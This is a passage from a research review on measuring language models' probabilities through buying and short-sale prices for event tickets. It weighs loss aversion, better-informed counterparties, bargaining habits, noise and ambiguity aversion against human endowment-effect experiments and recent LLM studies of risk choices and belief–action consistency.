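Yang and colleagues also built intervals by asking for an ordinary probability five times and taking the lowest and highest answers. This treats random variation as a range of beliefs. Even if a model's underlying belief is a single precise probability, and its answers are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between the lowest and highest answers averages 0.12 for five answers and 0.15 for ten.

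In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) obtained probability intervals by fine-tuning the same model several times with different settings and samples of the data. Their system commits to an answer only if its lowest probability across the versions exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. With three small open models, it committed on 73–91% of multiple-choice questions and was right on 89–98% of those. Corrupting the accompanying text reduced the share of questions on which it committed from 87–92% to 65–71%. The intervals are therefore informative, but they describe how the results of fine-tuning could have differed rather than which trades one finished model would accept.

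A narrow interval can also reflect overconfidence. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models gave 95% intervals for population statistics, and the true values fell outside them far more than 5% of the time. Those intervals were for quantities rather than probabilities, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's narrow interval as proof that it knows much.

### A better-informed counterparty

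Even an agent with a precise probability should be wary of someone eager to trade. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1985, for dealers on a stock exchange. A simple version applies to tickets.

Suppose the agent quotes its prices before a stranger decides whether to buy or sell. A share a of strangers know whether E will happen. They buy if it will and sell if it won't. The others know nothing and are equally likely to do either. If E is going to happen, the probability that a stranger wants to buy is

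a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2,

and if E is not going to happen, it is (1 − a)/2. By Bayes' rule, a stranger's wish to buy therefore multiplies the odds of E by (1 + a)/(1 − a), and a wish to sell divides them by the same factor. An agent that cares only about expected money breaks even if each price equals the probability it would assign after learning what the stranger wanted. With o for the original odds, p/(1 − p), its short-sale and buying prices satisfy

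s/(1 − s) = o(1 + a)/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b) = o(1 − a)/(1 + a).

If a is 0.2, the factor is 1.5. With p at 0.5, the agent buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60.

A loss-averse agent with λ = 1.5 would quote exactly the same prices. The two explanations predict the same prices at every probability when λ = (1 + a)/(1 − a). If a stays the same, quotes on different events cannot distinguish them, however many there are. The rain quotes are equally consistent with slight loss aversion and with a suspicion that about 6% of strangers know tomorrow's weather.

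The factors are equal only if the uninformed strangers buy and sell equally often. If 80% of them buy, perhaps because people enjoy betting that something will happen, a wish to sell is much stronger evidence that a stranger is informed than a wish to buy. With a still at 0.2 and p at 0.5, the buying price falls to 0.31 and the selling price to 0.57. The probability is then no longer midway between the quotes, even in log-odds.

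*Imprecise Probability I*, an online forum comment, connects imprecise probabilities with this kind of caution and treats the spread as a measure of how adversarial a situation is. In its example, traders widen their quotes around a company's earnings call because they expect private information to enter the market. However, imprecision and caution respond differently to evidence. A detailed weather report should narrow an imprecise belief about rain. The same report moves a wary dealer's quotes without narrowing their spread in log-odds, if it doesn't change the share of strangers who know the outcome.

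A language model has no trading partner unless the prompt describes one, but a request to "make a market" may be enough to suggest one who might know more about the weather. Drawing the price at random removes this reason for caution, because a random price carries no information about the weather.

### Habits of trade

People who expect to bargain have reason to open low when buying and high when selling, and a model may have learned to do the same from its training text. Suppose a seller values a ticket at v and meets a buyer whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Asking s gives an expected gain of (s − v)(1 − s), which is highest at s = (1 + v)/2. Similarly, a buyer who values the ticket at v and meets a seller whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 should offer v/2. At v = 0.43, the selling price is 0.715 and the buying price is 0.215. The spread is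 0.50 for any v.

People seem to carry such habits into experiments. Lunn and Lunn compared buying and selling prices with the value people revealed when choosing between an item and money. Relative to that value, people who valued the item less than others did asked for more, and those who valued it more offered less. Lunn and Lunn explain this with a model in which people act as if maximising their gain over a series of exchanges, and say that loss aversion does not predict the pattern.

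One hypothesis is that language models have picked up the same habits. They might also have learned the opposite, since their training rewards them for being helpful, and a model that treats the user as its trading partner might offer generous terms. For example, it might bid 0.46 and ask 0.40. Some models do show a reversed spread like this.

Späth's test, which uses an object of known value, can also detect imitated bargaining. If a model bids 0.50 for a voucher that is certain to pay 0.60, and asks 0.70 for it, it is probably haggling. The researcher can also remove the words "buy" and "sell" and have the model choose between two lists of payoffs. This should weaken imitated bargaining, but loss aversion should remain as long as the lists include losses.

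### Random variation

Suppose a model's buying and short-sale prices both vary at random around 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between one buying price and one selling price then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a spread of 0.06 from a single pair is weak evidence of a real difference. In about half of such pairs, the buying price would be higher than the selling price. The average over 50 pairs has a standard error of 0.01, so an average spread of 0.06 would be strong evidence of a real difference.

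*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) handles this variation by asking for each probability five times, in a context without actions or payoffs, and averaging the answers. Averaging five answers would reduce a standard deviation of 0.05 to about 0.022, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the answers share. Averaging can even hide a bias near 0 or 1. Prices there have room to err in only one direction, so the average buying and selling prices move the same way and no gap appears between them.

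Random variation in the model's answers can also create a spread, depending on how the researcher defines a limit. In the earlier invented example, the model accepted half of the offers to buy at 0.408. If the researcher instead defined the buying price as the price at which the model accepts 95% of offers, the fitted curve would put it at 0.321, which is 0.087 lower. With an equally steep selling curve, the same rule would raise the selling price by 0.087, adding about 0.17 to the spread. Using the price at which the model accepts half of the offers avoids this problem.

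### Preference or misunderstanding: experiments on people

People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. The textbook explanation is loss aversion, but some economists suspect that people misunderstand the questions. *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared when participants first had paid practice with the random-price rule.

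The practice rounds used lotteries, which are closer to tickets than mugs are. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the unpublished data from those rounds showed a significant and persistent gap. Their new experiments also found a gap for lotteries but none for mugs. The result for mugs is disputed, since Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, report a failed replication of Plott and Zeiler.

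In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied to an earlier draft by Isoni and colleagues, arguing that confusion could still explain the gap for lotteries. Some of the lotteries paid a fixed sum for certain, so the right price was obviously that sum. On average, about 23% of Isoni and colleagues' participants named the wrong price, compared with 3.4% of Plott and Zeiler's. But both experiments had a gap for lotteries, so these mistakes can't fully explain it.

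Plott and Zeiler also looked at extreme prices for risky lotteries. In Isoni and colleagues' data, 7.3% of selling prices were at or above the highest prize and 1.8% were at or below the lowest. Among buying prices, the proportions were 3.8% and 14.0%. Plott and Zeiler tentatively conjecture that being asked to sell makes people expect the better outcome and being asked to buy makes them expect the worse one. Very strong loss aversion might also produce some of these prices. If a language model's beliefs shifted with its role in this way, its buying and selling prices would reflect two different probabilities, and no formula could recover a single underlying probability.

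The largest study gives little support to loss aversion as an explanation for the price gap. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults and paid them according to some of their choices. Each participant priced two lottery tickets as both a buyer and an owner by choosing from lists of sums. One ticket had an even chance of paying 10,000 points, worth about $10.

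On average, people would sell a ticket for 90% of its expected value and buy it for 68%. For a ticket with an even chance of paying 1, that would mean prices of 0.45 and 0.34, both below the true probability. The selling price was higher for 58% of participants, the two prices were equal for 12%, and the buying price was higher, a reversed spread, for 30%. The lists were coarse, and other ways of reading them reduce the reversed share to as little as 15%. But careless mistakes don't fully explain the reversals, because people who had a reversed spread on one ticket had a 65% chance of also having a reversed spread on the other.

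If loss aversion caused the gap, more loss-averse people should have larger gaps. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways. Two of the measures had almost no relationship with the gap, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.07, and the third was negatively related to it. Buying and selling prices were also nearly unrelated to each other, with a correlation of −0.11 after correction for measurement error. Two measurements of the same kind of price agreed well, so random answers don't explain this result. Among participants with the top 5% of scores on a short intelligence test, the correlation between the two prices was 0.32, and loss aversion was associated with a larger gap in one of the six comparisons. It is unclear which of these groups a language model should resemble.

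The participants knew the chances of winning, so the gap could not come from an imprecise probability, but it could come from doubt about what a gamble is worth. Chapman and colleagues discuss a theory, *Cautious Utility*, in which people who have only a range of values in mind won't pay more than the lowest or sell for less than the highest. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* reports an experiment that fits this theory. The experimenters set the value of the goods and used the random-price rule, and the gap generally grew as they made the value or the outcome more uncertain.

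### Changing the prompt to find the cause

The table shows the spread to expect from each cause after a change to the prompt, and includes loss aversion for comparison. If several causes are present, a change may remove only part of the spread.

| Cause | Price drawn at random | Known-chance ticket | Owned-ticket sale instead of short sale | Average over many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise belief about E | Stays if the agent judges each price separately, but may close if it judges the whole arrangement by its worst case | Disappears | Same selling price if the agent changes nothing without unanimous support; equal to the buying price if it ranks options by their worst case | Stays |
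| Better-informed counterparty | Disappears | Disappears if nobody can know the result of the draw | Same selling price | Stays |
| Haggling | Shrinks if the model works out the rule, stays if it only imitates | Stays, even for a voucher that pays a certain sum | Probably a high selling price in both cases | Stays |
| Generous pricing | Reversed spread shrinks if the model works out the rule | Reversed spread stays | Probably a low selling price in both cases | Reversed spread stays |
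| Random variation | No systematic change | Smaller differences between answers if they came from new forecasts of E | No systematic change | Approaches zero |
| Loss aversion | Stays | Stays | Same selling price if the ticket is the reference point, lower if cash is | Stays |

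## What has been measured in language models' prices and risk choices

Few researchers have asked a language model for both a buying and a selling price for the same thing. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did so for everyday goods in *Sparks of Rationality*, and their models would sell for less than they would pay, the reverse of the usual human pattern. In many more studies, models chose between gambles with stated chances. In several of these, models that reason before answering weighted money and probability almost linearly, so they should accurately price a ticket whose chance of paying is stated. The evidence is less reassuring when the prompt doesn't state the chance, as with a ticket that pays if it rains.

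### Buying and selling everyday goods

Tak and colleagues described small items to the model, such as a plain white mug, a notebook, a travel umbrella and a raffle ticket. In one prompt, the model had just been given the item and was asked for the lowest price it would accept. In the other, it did not own the item and was asked for the most it would pay. In both, the model could name any dollar amount, and no payment rule applied.

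*Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) cites two meta-analyses of the endowment effect, in which people's selling prices were much higher than their buying prices, especially for goods with no ordinary market. All the models Tak and colleagues tested (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B) had lower selling prices than buying prices. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would pay $7.89 on average and sell for $5.17.

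One possible reason is that the model takes a request to sell as a sign that the owner wants to be rid of the item. Tak and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with two other selling prompts. In the first, the model had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it. In the second, the item was an unexpected gift and somebody else wanted to buy it. They also repeated all the questions after inducing sadness or disgust, either by telling the model to act out the emotion or by altering its internal activations:

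| Induced emotion | Sell: just given the item | Sell: wants to get rid of it | Sell: gift, with a buyer waiting | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.17 | $3.84 | $4.13 | $7.89 |
| Sadness, by prompt | $4.45 | $3.75 | $4.59 | $7.44 |
| Disgust, by prompt | $3.18 | $2.53 | $3.97 | $4.82 |
| Sadness, by activations | $5.21 | $5.23 | $3.97 | $9.95 |
| Disgust, by activations | $4.12 | $3.28 | $3.48 | $10.14 |

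Every selling price is below the buying price in its row. The "get rid of it" wording lowered selling prices in most rows, but they were still below buying prices with the gift wording, which doesn't suggest that the seller wants to get rid of the item. Tak and colleagues write that the gift wording raised prices relative to the "get rid of it" wording in all conditions, but their figures show one exception. When sadness was induced through activations, the gift wording lowered the price from $5.23 to $3.97.

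One suggested explanation is that training models to be helpful makes them quote a fair price instead of looking after their own interests. This could explain low selling prices, but fairness alone does not explain why buying prices are higher than selling prices, because a buyer and a seller who both wanted a fair price should name the same one. Generosity towards the trading partner fits better, since it would raise buying prices and lower selling prices.

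A more mundane explanation is that the model recalls shop prices when it buys and second-hand prices when it sells. If a new mug costs $8 in a shop and a stranger would give $5 for it, a model that repeated those figures would show a reversed gap even if it wasn't being generous. If this explanation is right, the reversal would not carry over to a ticket that pays $1, because such a ticket has no shop price. Separate results for the raffle ticket might have provided some evidence, but Tak and colleagues report only averages across the items.

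The wording of the questions could also matter, since each side of the trade had essentially one prompt. Reusens and colleagues found that the amount models would pay for hotel features varied widely when a prompt was paraphrased. Their study covers only buying, while Cedro and colleagues cover only the money a model would accept for an inconvenience. There, four models began to accept pain at half the tolerance threshold for €1 to €5, while GPT-4o began at almost €150. Because models differ this much, a buying price from one study and a selling price from another can't be used to measure the spread between buying and selling prices.

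### Gambles with stated chances

Tak and colleagues' other experiments measured the quantities that determine a ticket's price in prospect theory. In one, a model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of paying out. The gamble's expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, its choices switched sharply where the gamble's expected value equaled the sure sum.

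The model's decision weights, estimated from the sure sums it treated as equal to gambles at different probabilities, were close to the stated probabilities. The value it put on money was close to linear. To measure loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered even-chance gambles in which the gain and the loss each ranged from $5 to $14. They estimated a loss-aversion coefficient, λ, of about 1, meaning that the model weighed losses roughly as much as gains. An agent with these preferences would quote a price close to the stated chance both for buying a ticket and for selling it short.

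When run without reasoning, models often accepted gambles at about the same rate regardless of what the gambles were worth. In some fits, a larger possible loss made a model more likely to accept. Tak and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the task rather than a preference for losses.

The prompts for these gambles did not tell the models to maximise money, so the reasoning models did this by default. This behaviour need not mean that they wanted the money. In one printed example, Qwen3-4B chose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30.

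The default also depends on a neutral prompt. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Increasing a fear signal in its activations gradually raised its loss aversion, λ, from about 1 to about 1.5. For a ticket with an even chance of paying out, a λ of 1.5 alone would move the buying price from 0.50 to 0.40 and the short-sale price to 0.60.

Older models weighted probabilities less linearly. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reports that Binz and Schulz found GPT-3 overweighted rare outcomes and preferred guaranteed ones, as people do. It also describes later studies in which such biases shrank or disappeared. In its own experiments, GPT-4o was risk-neutral until a prompt gave it a personality. Of the five traits tested, openness to experience changed its risk-taking most. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol also came close to the expected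 value in Mikaelson and colleagues' test.

Even when a gamble's probabilities are stated, the prices a model names may not match its choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma-2-9B on gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100. They asked the model for the certainty equivalent of each gamble, and separately had it make a chain of 3,000 choices. After each choice, the preferred gamble stayed and a random new one replaced the other, so the chain spent more time on gambles the model liked. The choices gave a finely graded map of its preferences, while the certainty equivalents gave a much coarser one. Zhu and colleagues compare the maps visually and do not measure how often a choice contradicts a price, so the difference could lie largely in resolution. The difference is still a reason to check the prices a model names against its responses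 to accept-or-reject offers.

### The same numbers in different stories

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave language models the same gambles in different scenarios. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning). Each scenario offered a choice between half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points. In one version the points were gains, and in the other they prevented losses. Prospect theory predicts more gambling in the second version.

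The models' risk choices depended heavily on the story. In a championship game, they took the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when their team was behind and 0.8% of the time when the score was level. The effect reversed in a career decision, where they took the safe option 87.2% of the time when they faced decline and 41.6% when they faced an opportunity. There was little difference in a business merger.

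Payne regards the championship result as strong evidence of a human-like bias, but the models may have chosen to maximize their chance of winning the title rather than to gain points. A certain half-point lead wins the title in a level game, but holding the opponent back by half a point doesn't help a team that is 15 points behind. If the models chose this way, their choices don't show how they value gains and losses.

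When Payne removed the story and wrote the problem in symbols, o3 reported indifference in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When he required a choice, both models chose the certain option in every valid trial. Because the options had the same expected value, this could be a rule for breaking ties rather than risk aversion strong enough to lower a price noticeably. The equal values also limit what the stories can show, because calculating them correctly gives no reason to prefer any option. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated them correctly about 85% of the time and still chose the gamble more often when facing losses.

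Event tickets are best described plainly, because a model could price a ticket on rain differently if it is described as protection for a picnic rather than as a bet on the weather.

### Fitting prospect theory without calculation

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent models from calculating. They used 35 pairs of lotteries from an experiment that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed for people, and sampled each pair 256 times. They told the open models not to reason, and let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but not compute expected values. They fitted an exponent σ for the value of money, the loss-aversion factor λ, and the parameter γ of Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting function. All three would be 1 for an agent that is linear in money and probability and not loss-averse.

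| Model | σ | λ | γ | Acceptable fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Tanaka and colleagues) | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | Not assessed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 | Yes |
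| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues counted a fit as acceptable if its predicted choice rates were off by at most 0.20 on average and it beat random guessing by a modest margin. They did not test whether expected utility would fit as well. An acceptable fit doesn't guarantee meaningful parameters. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest average error, 0.047, but its λ of 0.010 implies that losses barely affect its choices, and Wang and colleagues treat that value as a sign of irregular choices. The fitted weight on a 10% chance is 0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.001 for GPT-5-Mini, so the models with acceptable fits have no common pattern of weights.

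If Gemini's parameters also applied to tickets, Gemini would buy a ticket with a 50% chance at 0.31 and sell it short at 0.69. It would buy a ticket with a 10% chance at 0.012 and sell it short at 0.058, both well below the stated chance. Qwen3-4B's near-linear values would put all four prices close to the stated chances.

Some of the apparent distortion may come from the fitting method. Wang and colleagues' formula for the probability of a choice has no separate parameter for random variation. Suppose a model is risk-neutral and one lottery is worth $5 more than another on average. With σ at 1, the formula predicts that the model picks the better lottery 99.3% of the time. If noise lowers that to 80%, the fit has to change σ, λ or γ to account for the mistakes. The formula that Tak and colleagues fitted to choices between gambles and sure sums does include a parameter for how sharply choices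 respond to value.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models follow prospect theory more closely, though their 14-billion-parameter model fits the theory worse than their Mistral model, which has half as many parameters. They forbade the models from calculating, to imitate the quick answers expected from people. The results are therefore a poor guide to how current reasoning models behave when they can calculate, but may be relevant to prices a model must give without reasoning.

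### Chances that the prompt does not state

Tak and colleagues also offered models a choice between two urns, with the same prize for drawing a red ball from either. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 in unknown proportions. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more consistently than people do. Without reasoning, Olmo3-7B appeared indifferent, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options.

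*Ambiguity aversion*, the tendency to avoid bets with unknown chances, could create a spread between buying and selling prices for event tickets. Suppose a model values a ticket on red from the unknown urn at 0.45 and a ticket on black at 0.45. Selling red short is the same bet as buying black, so a consistent model would pay up to 0.45 for red but sell it short only for 0.55 or more. A ticket on rain could show the same spread if the model treats the chance of rain as unknown.

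The urn experiment can't show how large this spread would be. A model that values the unknown ticket at 0.499 would choose the known urn just as reliably as one that values it at 0.20. Models broke ties in favour of certainty in Payne's symbolic problems, so they might also break ties in favour of a known chance. Varying the number of red balls in the known urn until the model is indifferent would measure the size of the discount. Economists call the known chance at that point the *matching probability*.

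Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with words. The model chose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described only by a phrase, such as "likely". By raising the stated chance from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points, they estimated where the model would be indifferent. The table compares some of these estimates with the numbers that people attach to the same phrases:

| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
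|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| Likely | 80% | 65.0% | 50.1% | 45.7% |
| Somewhat likely | 70% | 46.1% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Possible | 60% | 55.0% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

An estimate below 5% means the model usually preferred even the smallest stated chance to the phrase. Wang and colleagues describe the models' readings of the phrases as broadly similar to people's, which is true of the order of the phrases but not of many of the numbers. Slightly more often than not, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a 5% chance of $100 to being "somewhat likely" to win it.

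This may reflect a very large discount for vagueness, but some of the phrases also cover probabilities lower than the numbers people assign them. A one-in-a-thousand chance is "possible", so preferring a stated 5% chance to a "possible" one isn't clearly a mistake. To separate the meaning of a phrase from a dislike of vagueness, a researcher would also have to ask the model, outside any gamble, what probability the phrase stands for.

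When Wang and colleagues put phrases into the original lotteries and fitted prospect theory again, the parameters changed. For Qwen2.5-14B, they replaced 10% and 90% with "very unlikely" and "almost certain", which the model's earlier choices had matched to 11% and 92%. With both lotteries in words, its probability-weighting parameter γ rose from 0.90 to 1.74, which lowers the weight on a 10% chance from 0.12 to 0.02. Its loss-aversion parameter λ rose from 1.91 to 2.53. The theory also fitted this model's choices better when the lotteries were in words than in numbers, so the wording did not simply make its choices more erratic.

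For Qwen2.5-32B, the phrases matched the probabilities they replaced much less closely. "Somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model's choices had matched that phrase to 46%. The other outcome of the same lottery was described as "almost certain", and two outcomes that exclude each other can't fit both descriptions. The model's λ may therefore have risen from 1.21 to 1.82 because the lottery was confusing, rather than because it used words instead of numbers.

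Together these results suggest that a model's prices are closest to linear when it can turn the question into arithmetic, as it can when the chance is stated and it has room to reason. Wang and colleagues restricted calculation and, where they used phrases, also removed the numbers. In Payne's experiments the models could calculate, but the options always tied. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in models, prompts and methods. When Tak and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, reasoning brought choices about stated chances closer to expected value, but Qwen3-8B's choices between the urns were erratic and varied considerably across the two settings. Payne found no systematic difference in framing effects between models with and without extended reasoning.

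A reasoning model pricing a ticket on rain might estimate the chance of rain and price the ticket as if the prompt had stated that number. Or it might treat the ticket like the unknown urn and bid less than its estimate implies. The near-linear results for stated chances don't show which it would do.

### The missing experiment

A limited search of research papers in October 2026 found no study that asked language models for both a buying and a selling price for tickets on real events and then compared the prices with what happened. Several studies include parts of that experiment.

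*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* comes closest to eliciting probabilities through buying and selling prices. One of its prompts describes a case and offers a contract that pays out if a named event happens. The model states a probability, then decides whether to buy the contract at a set price. Repeating the offer at other prices would give a buying price, but the prompt has no option to sell. Another prompt offers a choice between a flat fee for handling the case and a larger fee payable only if the event happens. Someone who owns the contract faces the same choice when deciding whether to sell or keep it, but this prompt doesn't mention ownership. Comparing the two formats could therefore show whether the word "buy" affects the price.

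In *MarketBench* (2026), models bid for software tasks in auctions with a randomly drawn reserve price, much like Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's rule, and their profit depends on whether they succeed at the task. But the researchers compute each bid from the model's stated probability of success and its estimated costs instead of asking the model for a bid. Across six models, the average stated probability ranged from 61% to 93%, while actual success rates were all between 75% and 81%. Asking for bids separately could have shown whether they reflect the models' chances of success more accurately than the stated probabilities do.

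In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) likewise calculate the profit a trader could make from models' stated probabilities, without asking the models for prices. The agents in PredictionMarketBench can trade both sides of real event contracts, but they trade at market prices. A completed trade therefore shows only that the agent accepted the market price, not the highest price it would have paid or the lowest it would have accepted.

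Suitable events are easy to find. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) collects models' forecasts on prediction-market questions before the outcomes are known and scores them afterwards. Researchers could also ask the models for a buying price, a short-sale price and a price for a ticket they already own, each in a fresh context. For comparison, they could ask for the same prices, in the same format, on tickets with a known chance of paying out.

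The existing evidence does not predict whether the spread between selling and buying prices will be positive or negative. If models are generous with tickets, as they may be with mugs, the selling price will be below the buying price, and a trader could profit from the difference. If they avoid bets with unknown chances, the short-sale price will be above the buying price. The same model could do both, setting a low price for a ticket it owns and a high price for one it would have to sell short.

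Repeated prompts would be enough to measure the spread between a model's buying and selling prices, but finding out which price is more accurate would require the outcomes of many events. If a model quoted 0.40 and 0.46 for each of a large set of unrelated events, about 1,100 of them would have to resolve before the standard error of their observed frequency fell to 0.015, a quarter of the difference between the two prices.

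## Whether a model's bets agree with its stated probabilities and with each other

A researcher can check a model's bets before the events happen by comparing them with its stated probabilities and with each other. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.60 but declines to buy a ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if it rains. Its stated probability may have little to do with its choices, or it may buy only when the price is further below that probability. A model that would buy the ticket for 0.46 and sell one short for 0.40 has a more serious problem, because a trader can take both sides and gain 0.06 whether or not it rains.

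### Bets at market prices

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), later retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues found that models often bet against their own probabilities. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. All the questions had opened after the models' training data ended. The team obtained each model's probability in two ways, by asking for a number and by measuring how strongly the model favoured "T" over "F" as a one-letter answer. They then told the model the crowd's current probability, which served as the price, and asked how much of $100 it would bet and on which side.

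One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, with a price of 0.454 for Yes. A model that gives Yes a probability of 0.60 should bet on Yes at that price. Pal and colleagues tried two goals, logarithmic utility and linear utility. If the model has $100, the Kelly formula for logarithmic utility gives a stake of (0.60 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454) of its money, or about $27. With linear utility, the best stake is the whole $100.

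No model bet on the side favoured by its own probability in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the Kelly stake, on average, than a stake of zero would have been. Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin at a price of 0.25, so those models could do the calculation when they knew the probability.

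The models may have bet on new estimates rather than ignored their beliefs, because the betting prompt revealed the crowd's probability and asked the model to form its own estimate before betting. A sensible forecaster would move towards the crowd. That alone would not change the side of the bet, because Yes is still the better bet at any estimate between 0.454 and 0.60. But after a large move, the new estimate would be so close to the price that random variation could determine which side the model chose.

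Random variation could lower the agreement to about one half, but not much further, so the GPT models' results must have a systematic cause. One possible cause is the worked example in the printed prompt, in which a bettor whose probability for Yes is ten points above the price bets on Yes. A model that copied the example would bet on Yes even if it had earlier given Yes a low probability. The direction of each model's bets was also stable between the two goals, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.90, so the bets had some consistent basis other than the probability that Pal and colleagues had measured.

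Good calibration did not make a model's actions much more consistent with its probabilities, and in some comparisons better calibration went with less consistency. Pal and colleagues also studied other actions, such as whether a model sticks to an answer when a user objects. The confidence that models stated had an average calibration error of 0.13, against 0.43 for confidence computed from their one-letter answers. Yet stated confidence matched the models' actions less well, scoring 0.36 against 0.47 on a measure where higher is better. Pal and colleagues suggest that the usual methods of measuring confidence may miss the belief a model acts on, and also that a model may have no fixed belief.

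### One belief behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested whether a single number for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions. Models judged 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

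Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked for the probability in some form, and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four decision problems, each in three ways. For example, a prompt might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, tell it that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offer a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. A model that maximises expected value would make the same choice in all three versions. Taking this bet is equivalent to buying five tickets at 0.20 each, and the bets in the other three problems correspond to prices of about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.33.

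Let z be the model's belief in a case and P the probability that it chooses to act. Smolin and Wilder assumed that

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z)),

with separate values of α and β for each decision prompt, and β above zero so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. They estimated these values on some cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the model's probability reports and predicted its decisions, and then did the reverse.

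On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of the nine models and much lower for the weak ones. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions, so one belief per case seems to be enough in these domains.

The fitted curves also show how strong a belief each model needed before it would act. The weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was not described as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model. If a model accepted a bet at a price of 0.20 only when its belief was at least 0.27, for example, its buying price would understate its belief. A loss-averse agent with λ = 1.5 would behave this way, but a model might also hesitate because recommending a bet on a patient's illness seems inappropriate.

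None of the prompts let the model sell a ticket, so the experiment can't show whether this reluctance produces a gap between its buying and selling prices. If a model dislikes bets in general, it should also want extra money to sell a ticket short. If it instead forms a lower probability whenever a prompt mentions a bet, its short-sale price should fall along with its buying price.

Part of the disagreement with Pal and colleagues comes from what each study counts as consistent. A model that buys at 0.20 only when its belief is above 0.40 is perfectly predictable, so it would score highly on Smolin and Wilder's main measure. In the Metaculus experiment, which required the model to choose a side, the same model would often choose the wrong one. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because Smolin and Wilder also fitted one common rule to two of the three presentations, and it still accurately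 predicted the most capable models' choices in the third. Their models included GPT-5.6 Terra, which is much newer than GPT-4o, and the odds they offered contained no information about the case.

### Tests that work for any preferences

A model that turns down a favourable bet might be risk-averse rather than inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with two tests. The first checks whether a model's action helps predict a diagnosis once its stated probability is known. If the action does not help, the stated probability is *sufficient*.

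Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate contexts, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model used to choose those 40, about 12 of them should have the disease, since 30% of all 100 do. If 20 of them have it, the diagnoses contain information that is missing from the stated probability.

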